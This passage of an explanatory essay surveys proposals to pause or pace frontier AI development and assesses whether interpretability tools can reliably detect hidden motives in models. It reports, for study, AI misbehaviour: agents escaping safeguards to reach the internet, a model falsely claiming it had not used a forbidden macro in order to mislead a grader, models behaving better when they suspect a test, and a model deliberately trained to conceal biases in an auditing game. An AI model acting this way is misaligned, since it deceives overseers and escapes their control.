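Plan A is therefore closer to very slow development than to a halt, and companies eventually build superintelligence under it. Under Plan B, the fallback, Americans slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, which resembles what Amodei proposed in 2025.

Lifland objects to relying on a lead from the start because the lead is too short. The group does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps with the research. It thinks that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that an American pause would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. If making AI safe takes five years and the lead is six months, using the whole lead (*s* = 1) provides a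 tenth of the time needed.

This objection depends on the estimate of how long safety will take, which nobody can measure. Still, Amodei himself forecast in April 2025 that a dependable "MRI for AI" would take five to ten years, which is closer to "many years" than to a buffer of one or two.

A pause during the talks uses up the lead that Plan B would need if the talks failed. On the 2025 estimate, the Americans would have no lead left after six months without a deal. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) raises a related worry about timing in *Against SURA*. He supports working for a global pause. If that fails, he wants the leading companies to stop at the last safe moment before superintelligence, when the AIs available to help with alignment research are most capable. He opposes stopping alone with no plan for what to do if the race continues.

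Lifland does have such a plan. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends, against Alexander, a version of the unilateral pause that also has one. In it, a company stops capability research, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. Scher and colleagues would object to waiting for the last safe moment, because they think nobody can recognise it. Alexander's plan also needs AIs that are strong enough to help with alignment and trustworthy enough to believe, and researchers can't yet check whether an AI is trustworthy.

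### What would be enough to resume

Most of these proposals come with a condition for ending the halt, though some of the conditions are vague:

| Proposal | What stops | When it may resume |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training above the level of GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
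| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general models | When developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control |
| ControlAI | Development of superintelligence | No condition given |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research that makes AI more capable | When alignment researchers have succeeded for years and agree on methods that work, misuse is under control, and one cautious, globally monitored project does the building |
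| Lifland | AI research and development | Slowly, under a deal or after talks fail; the aim is to build dangerous systems only with high confidence that they are safe |

None of these conditions explicitly requires interpretability. A mathematical proof that a training method produces the intended goals could presumably serve instead, if anyone found one. But it is hard to see how scientists could agree that a superintelligent system was safe without looking inside it, since a deceptive system could behave well in every test. Opacity is also a main source of the danger in the first step of MIRI's argument. Interpretability is therefore probably necessary for ending a halt under these conditions, but not sufficient. A perfect scan could reveal that a model had bad goals without revealing how to give it good ones, and it would do nothing about unemployment or the concentration of power, which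 Scher and colleagues also want governments to address before development resumes.

Another difficulty with the agreement's condition is that researchers must build a record of success while training only small models, whereas Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear in much stronger ones. Success on small models would therefore be weak evidence about the systems that matter, and a sceptic could reasonably refuse ever to be convinced. Amodei's 2025 proposal has a similar problem, because the leaders wait for evidence that only a slowdown would provide. Plan A partly avoids the problem by letting companies build stronger models in small steps, though every step carries some risk.

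### The benefits a halt would forgo

Amodei's second reason for rejecting a pause is that AI will bring great benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A long halt would mean that many other people die before a cure for their disease arrives.

A rough calculation shows how much the length of a halt matters. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, and that a halt would remove a 10% risk of AI killing all 8 billion people alive. The halt would then save 800 million lives in expectation, but 30 million people would die each year whom AI could have saved. The deaths would outnumber the lives saved after about 27 years, or after less than three if the halt removed only one percentage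 point of risk. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would count heavily in favour of a halt, and every benefit of AI apart from longer lives. On these assumptions, a ten-year halt is easy to defend at a 10% risk. Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt of "potentially decades", which would need a higher risk or some weight on people not yet born.

Advocates reply that a halt would preserve much of AI's benefit. Under the agreement, people could keep using today's models, and developers could build specialised ones for medicine or driving. Plan A would give up even less. According to Rodriguez and Cox, economic growth would roughly double every year under the plan. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people can enjoy the abundance only if they avoid the risks.

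Some people also fear that a halt would never end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) finds this strange, and compares it to a person on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, she argues, future people are unlikely to forget about it. Her argument is persuasive for Plan A, where development continues, but less so for the agreement. Under the agreement, both the US and China would have to consent to resuming, and either could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

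### Could a hidden project continue?

A government might sign the agreement and then train a forbidden model in secret. At the speeds above, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under two weeks, and Scher and colleagues are not sure that inspectors would find a site of that size. The same cluster would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times larger. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about four months, but intelligence services could probably find it. The agreement would therefore be much better at stopping very large runs than small violations, as long as the ban on research holds and secret projects do not discover methods that need less compute.

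Inspectors would start with incomplete records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. If inspectors missed 1% of these chips, between 1,000 and 10,000 would remain hidden. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government might have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence itself.

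### "Infeasible and undesirable"

The blog of the Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, gives the political objection at more length than Amodei does (IGP, 2026). It argues that every government and every firm in the computer industry would have to comply. Countries such as the United States, China, Russia and India would not trust one another enough to stop or to let foreigners inspect their computers, and each would gain by cheating. Even if inspectors caught a large state cheating, nobody could force it to comply. The group adds that a working moratorium would require worldwide surveillance of computing.

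Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the political will did not exist in 2025, and they suggest starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. They respond to the surveillance objection by arguing that, without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. That may well be worse, but it does not remove the objection to giving two governments authority over the world's large computers. Lifland's answer on feasibility is more practical, since his sequence only requires governments to try for a deal and includes steps to take if they fail. A critic of this approach would have to argue that the downsides of the attempt itself are too great.

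Amodei's reasons for calling a pause undesirable depend partly on a pause being infeasible. His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a strong objection to an American pause that China ignores. But if every country observed a global halt, China would stop too, and the objection would apply only to the risk of cheating.

His remaining reason is that he thinks AI can be built safely. In the second pacing essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he says, the risk can be very small. This is his real disagreement with the advocates, who think no choice a developer can make today is good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On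 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Nobody has shown that careful work can do the same for far more capable ones, and under the advocates' rule Amodei has to show it.

Delay has made a halt harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, partly because running the models of August 2025 did not seem enough to advance AI research much. By September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. If existing models can do that, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as what they train, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive and perhaps impossible.

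## The case for slowing the leaders as well

By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They also wrote that Anthropic tests every new model by having it make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude was much weaker at choosing which problems to work on, so people still did that.

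If the trend continues, AI systems could eventually design and build more capable successors with less and less human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark thought this might happen before most institutions were ready.

### A conditional offer to slow down

They wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic expected to use that option itself on two conditions. Somebody would have to build systems that let developers check whether others around the world had really slowed down, and the other developers at or near the frontier would have to slow down in a way those systems could confirm.

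An agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark expected verification to be harder than for nuclear weapons, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead. They thought a pause by one company alone "accomplishes much less", because it would change who led without starting the wider public deliberation they wanted.

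Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. ControlAI objected that Anthropic had asked only for the option to pause and had not committed to using it. When CNN asked Clark whether the company wanted the industry to slow down, he began by answering, "We're going to keep building it." ControlAI is right about the text. "We expect that we would" is a forecast, and nobody could yet have held Anthropic to it because the verification systems did not exist. The company did promise to research such systems. ControlAI also predicted that the companies would change little in practice. Anthropic's conduct in November partly tests that prediction.

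### The employees' letter

In late July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that the signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. The signers, who later numbered 1,171, include Amodei, Clark and Olah from Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

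According to the letter, the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may therefore need to buy time, but every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all frontier developers together. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

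ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, goes further than the letter, which someone who thought the present pace was fine could have signed as long as they wanted the means to slow down later. Some signers wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies take the danger seriously, but it leaves open how and when to slow down.

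### Why Amodei changed course

In June, Amodei still described AI systems acting on their own as a danger that might follow the risks from hacking and biological weapons. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons.

One was that AI had drastically sped up progress in AI research since about the summer. The other was the incident with OpenAI's misaligned agents. It did little damage, but he feared that more capable agents behaving the same way could be catastrophic within 6 to 12 months.

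He had not supported a slowdown earlier because he thought nobody could have used the extra time well in 2023. He argued that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them. He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used it for alignment.

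This argument alone doesn't justify starting the slowdown now. If more capable models make better subjects, a year spent studying the models of 2028 should be worth even more. His two reasons supply the missing step. If progress is accelerating and the agents are already misbehaving, researchers cannot count on a safe year later. Pause advocates would object that if the hardest alignment problems appear only in much stronger systems, as Scher and colleagues expect, today's models may still be too much like bacteria to be useful subjects.

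Amodei does not count a halt as pacing, but others use the word more broadly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear, and the first of its four methods is a temporary pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht contrasts pacing with a pause. He likes the idea of choosing a speed but complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice.

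### Three steps, from one company to the world

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the evaluation group METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Banks already have something similar, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among their staff.
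2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

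The first step slows nobody down. Amodei puts it first because any later promise to slow down would be hard to believe if no outsider could check it, a problem Favaro and Clark had raised in June. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

The second step deals with a weakness in the 2025 plan, which had no way to make the leading American companies slow down together and so use more of their lead over China.

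### Five principles for a law

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law to make the second step binding. It has five parts:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies must assess a new frontier model each time they begin to train it or to use it internally, and must publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, must test frontier models.
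3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require every frontier company to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company that has built a significantly more capable model must wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Capabilities must not run ahead of safety. Amodei favours blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

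The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

The waiting period is the most novel of the five. Amodei points out that AI companies have used AI for years for routine tasks such as writing code to filter training data, so a ban on all use of AI in AI research would make little sense. But an AI might also build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and he thinks no company should allow that. A waiting period avoids having to draw an exact line between the two, and it lets people study a new model before it helps build the next one.

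Unlike a general slowdown, it also favours safety research. The rule as he describes it restricts work on capabilities, so during the wait interpretability researchers could presumably use the new model when its builders could not. That advantage depends on telling the two kinds of work apart, which can be hard, since a better understanding of models may help people train stronger ones. For safety compute, Lifland and colleagues suggest making companies publish nearly all the code and results it produces, which would give them little reason to hide capability research there.

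Someone also has to check that a company is waiting. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that this requires audited records of how the company uses all of its compute. Without these records, the company could run the restricted model on unmonitored chips, and an embedded evaluator who saw only the declared projects would miss it.

The fifth principle is harder to apply, because a regulator would have to judge whether a model's safety had improved enough. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but expects its judgements to be contested, because risk assessment is so immature. Interpretability is meant to provide better evidence for these judgements. If it is not ready, the regulator faces the same problem that made Amodei oppose mandatory brain scans in 2025. A regulator can enforce a waiting period without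 judging whether safety has improved enough.

### What changed after 2025

Several parts of Amodei's position stayed the same:

| Question | 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When should the leaders slow down? | Later, using part of a lead over China | Now |
| What should the law require? | Disclosure of safety practices | Risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, waiting periods and a power to block models |
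| Should the US seek an agreement with China? | Not part of the plan | Yes, as far as it can verify compliance |
| Should chip controls on China continue? | Yes | Yes |
| Should frontier development halt? | No | No, unless nobody can build AI safely |
| Who should build powerful AI first? | Democracies | Democracies |

Amodei restates the third step in Part 2 as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz notes that Amodei asks Congress for three export control bills, MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. Amodei also argues that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Parrack (2026) makes a similar argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, based on America having about nine times China's AI compute.

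The controls now have a somewhat different job, which is to protect the lead while the companies are already using it.

The biggest change is that the leaders no longer wait for proof of danger before slowing down. A waiting period applies to every significantly stronger model, whether or not anyone has found a fault in it, so the rule does not depend on evidence that interpretability has yet to provide. The fifth principle also moves some of the burden of proof back to the developers, who would have to improve safety before going further. Advocates of a halt want a stricter rule, under which developers would have to show that superintelligence was safe before continuing at all.

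### What Anthropic did in November

Alongside the proposed law, Amodei announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could first improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

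Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on the capabilities of later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said the wait could get longer over time. For now it is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to require.

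Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake delay would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. Outsiders cannot settle this without records of how Anthropic used its chips, though the staff transfers are harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle.

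OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. ControlAI had predicted in June that little would change. That was too pessimistic about whether companies would act, though it may have been more accurate about how much time their actions would gain.

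### How much time pacing would gain

The AI Futures Project put these measures into its model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland reports the results for two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, which would let companies fully automate AI research. The second, later milestone is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay | Share of one extra year |
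|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | 17% |
| | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 29–42% |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | 4% |
| | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 8% |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Under 1% |

The first two rows assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous because Amodei's rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, and a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. The figures for 14 days assume that Anthropic keeps up its experiment the whole time AI is taking over AI research. All the figures are medians of wide distributions, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer.

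A simplified calculation shows why a waiting period can have a larger effect later on. Researchers keep working during the wait, but with the older model. If the new model would make them *r* times as fast, then a wait of *d* days costs them

*d* × (1 − 1/*r*) days.

Suppose that *d* is 75 and *r* is 1.5. In 75 days with the old model, the researchers do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so they lose 25 days. They lose another 25 during the next model's waiting period. After three models they have lost 75 days, the length of one waiting period. The delay is longer for the second milestone because reaching it takes more models. It also grows if AI starts to contribute more, because *r* is then larger.

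Delaying a pretraining run does much less, because researchers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models, then use what they learn when the run begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even a week would be a small part of the six weeks that Amodei calls very substantial.

These delays are short compared with the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's 14-day wait would provide about 2% to 4% of that time before full automation of AI research, and the legal waiting period would provide about 8% to 17%. Amodei has not claimed that either would provide all of it. He presents the 14-day wait as an experiment, wants an agency to be able to lengthen the legal one, and has four other principles. Lifland and colleagues had suggested in August that companies should use only models at least nine months old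 for AI research.

Amodei puts American companies at most 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If that is right and China keeps its present speed, slowing down by a year or two would cost them the whole lead and, in most cases, leave them behind. He nevertheless says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. This could be true if chip controls lengthened the lead, or if China agreed to slow down as well. Lifland and colleagues add a third possibility, that American pacing would itself slow China because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and less advanced methods to steal. That depends heavily on how much of China's progress relies on American models.

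Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter method: limiting the share of compute that a company spends on capability research and leaving the rest for serving customers or studying safety. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by about a year. The cap would be a drastic change for a company like the one in their example, which spends 64% of its compute on capability research. Even so, they think a year would most likely be too little to prevent AI from taking control, and they want governments to use it to set up a longer-lasting arrangement.

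*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a forum post from the same group, rates the cap as about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. The cap slows research immediately, but a waiting period does more over the long term. Political feasibility aside, the post recommends using both.

More compute for safety research could also reduce the risk without any slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it would be 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it would be 25%. In both cases, the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. But the model limits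 how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it cannot show what a slowdown of several years would achieve. It also assumes that compute spent on safety research produces knowledge that makes later models safer.

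## Would more time make interpretability reliable?

More time for interpretability helps only if researchers can use it to understand models better. In April 2025 Amodei forecast a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, with a nearer goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. Twenty months later the tools are in regular use. In October Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, that all its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include evidence from interpretability. Regular use doesn't make the tools reliable, though. To measure reliability, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so they usually plant the faults themselves.

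### The auditing game

Anthropic built such a model for its 2025 auditing game, the exercise that Amodei cited as an early sign of promise. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The fictional paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which are models that score another model's answers during training. The biases included liking recipes that contain chocolate and, more harmfully, disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

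The finished model had dozens of odd habits, all driven by a motive to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Auditors had to find that motive to win, and several of the 2025 teams did. But according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that helped auditors win in earlier experiments worked by leading them to the training data behind the habits.

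In a later version with AI agents as auditors, the agents could win when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

Developers have their own training data, so this kind of help is still useful. But the data behind a dangerous motive might be extremely rare, or the motive might not come from any particular documents. In those cases, an "MRI" would have to find the motive in the model itself.

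### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, are an attempt to do this. They translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Since nobody has a correct translation to compare them with, the method judges a text by whether a second model can recover the activation from it:

1. Researchers run some text through the model they want to study, the target, and record the activation *h* at one layer and one position.
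2. A copy of the target, the verbalizer, receives *h* in a slot where a word would normally go. It writes a few short passages describing *h*.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads the passages without seeing *h* and produces an estimate of it, *ĥ*.
4. The training procedure measures the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that error, and it rewards the verbalizer for passages that led to a small one.

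The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as

score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The procedure doesn't require the passages to make sense to a person, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on readable summaries written by another Claude model, which alone brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4. In early runs without this step, the text sometimes turned to gibberish while the score went up. The researchers also looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the finished passages, shuffling them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems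 to lie in the plain meaning. The researchers think a code would probably appear with enough further training.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the passages describe. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the passages at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (and "carrots" to "cheese"), ran both versions through the reconstructor, and shifted the model's activation in the direction of the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house", as intended. The model was evidently planning its rhyme, and the passages partly captured that plan.

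### What the auditors found with it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the auditing game to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained the autoencoder on generic text and did not let the agent search the target's training data. Anthropic reports that the agent found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of its attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found a passage that described this as a known bias of reward models.

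One new method raised the success rate at least fourfold, about a year after Amodei wrote that every advance would help. But the agent still failed at least 85% of the time, even though its instructions stated that the model was misaligned. Repeating the audit helps less than it seems to. If each attempt had an independent 12–15% chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one success 72–80% of the time. But attempts with the same tool tend to miss the same things, and in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten reports was right.

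The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer of this model represents the biases of reward models, and they trained the autoencoder there. A real auditor might not have that hint. The output of autoencoders trained at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the motive. The autoencoder's usefulness also depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent had only the pretraining documents, it often found the fictional paper almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing. When it had all the training data, it mostly searched the data from later stages, and the autoencoder raised its success rate.

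The method has also been useful on models that nobody had deliberately sabotaged. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The passages suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a kind of code shortcut) after being told not to, then added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The passages described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although nothing in the model's written output described it that way.

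The method can also detect whether a model suspects that it is being tested, which matters because that suspicion may make it behave better. The passages contained signs of suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and in 16% of the runs of a test for destructive actions, where the model never voiced it. For ordinary conversations with users, the figure was below 1%. Nobody can check what the model really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect its suspicion, for instance by making the test questions more realistic. The readings changed as expected, which is good evidence that they track something real, but the percentages may be quite inaccurate. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the passages showed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did, apparently because the researchers sampled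 only fifty positions from a very long response.

### Can anyone trust the text?

The passages often contain false details. When the researchers ran the method on a text about Korean historical records, for example, one passage named a source that the text never mentioned. Readers can easily catch such errors by checking the original text. Claims about the general theme are right more often than specific claims, and claims that recur at several neighbouring positions are more likely to be true. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not remove them.

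Nobody can check a claim about the model's reasoning against the original text in this way. The verbalizer is itself an opaque language model and could produce a plausible explanation that goes beyond what the activation contains. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. The model may be unable to describe its own trigger even though other techniques can detect it.

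The method is also too slow to run on long transcripts. It generates about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. An agent can produce far more than that. Other tools need less computation, such as the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear calculation at each intermediate layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

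Anthropic uses the autoencoders mainly to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then try to confirm by other means. This works well when a passage makes researchers suspect a problem, because a false alarm only creates some extra work. It gives much less support for concluding that a model has no problems, which is what a developer needs to know before releasing it.

### Nanda's argument

A few weeks after Amodei's April 2025 essay, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of the field, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He doubts that current lines of research, in interpretability or anything else, will produce highly reliable ways to check whether a superintelligent system is safe. A short summary of the post gives three reasons on the interpretability side: the methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to compare the results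 with, and it is very hard to prove that a model contains no deception. Researchers who find none may still have missed the part that matters, however much of the model they have examined. Testing the model's behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently intelligent model could get around the tests.

In the comments on the post, one reader proposed a way around the problem of proving a negative. Someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run just that part and leave out the rest, where any deception would have to be. Another agreed in principle but said that, as far as they knew, no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20–50% of the tiny piece of a model it addressed. A third thought researchers could settle for less, because a nearly aligned AI would either help to align its successors or deceive people on a growing scale. Interpretability would then need to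 show only whether deception was high and rising or low and falling, which is much easier if those are the only two cases.

Nanda still wants people to invest in interpretability, as one layer in a set of defences. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an interpretability tool misses half. If their misses are independent, only 10% of deceptive models get past both, so even a fairly poor tool halves the risk. If the tool misses every model that fools the tests, it adds nothing. Interpretability is therefore most valuable when it fails for different reasons from the other checks. There is some reason to think it does, because a model can control its words more easily than its activations.

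This reply gives a reason to keep researching interpretability, but it weakens the case for buying time. A safeguard that catches half of deceptive models might not justify releasing a model that could take control from humanity. Nanda saw three options for superintelligence: don't build it, rely on less capable AI systems to find better methods first, or deploy it without fully reliable safeguards. Pause advocates would not build it until the second option had worked.

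One commenter, who works on ways to control untrusted AIs, doubted that evidence from a model's activations, rather than its behaviour, could convince other people that the model was deceptive. If the commenter is right, Amodei's plan would face a serious obstacle even with a good tool, because in 2025 he hoped that interpretability would provide the compelling evidence that makes companies slow down.

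### Two teams change direction

By the end of 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that the team would instead work directly on problems blocking a safe transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most things). The team would measure its progress by how well it did on concrete tasks, such as finding a planted goal or stopping a model from behaving differently when tested.

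Nanda, Engels and colleagues were disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious interpretability work, including their own. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations with a significant error that "shows no signs of going away". They had expected classifiers based on the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Most existing techniques also struggled with large models acting as agents in complex environments and reasoning at length, the behaviour that had come to matter most.

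Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Interpretability researchers then found a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find the direction, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers repaired the safety test while understanding very little of what went on inside the model.

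Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. It used to aim mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking the model down into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing how models think at other levels of abstraction. One reason is the need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

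Models are also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes interpretability more urgent. But if reading a model's written reasoning catches fewer problems every year, interpretability has to catch more just to keep the total from falling.

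### What happened to the "MRI"?

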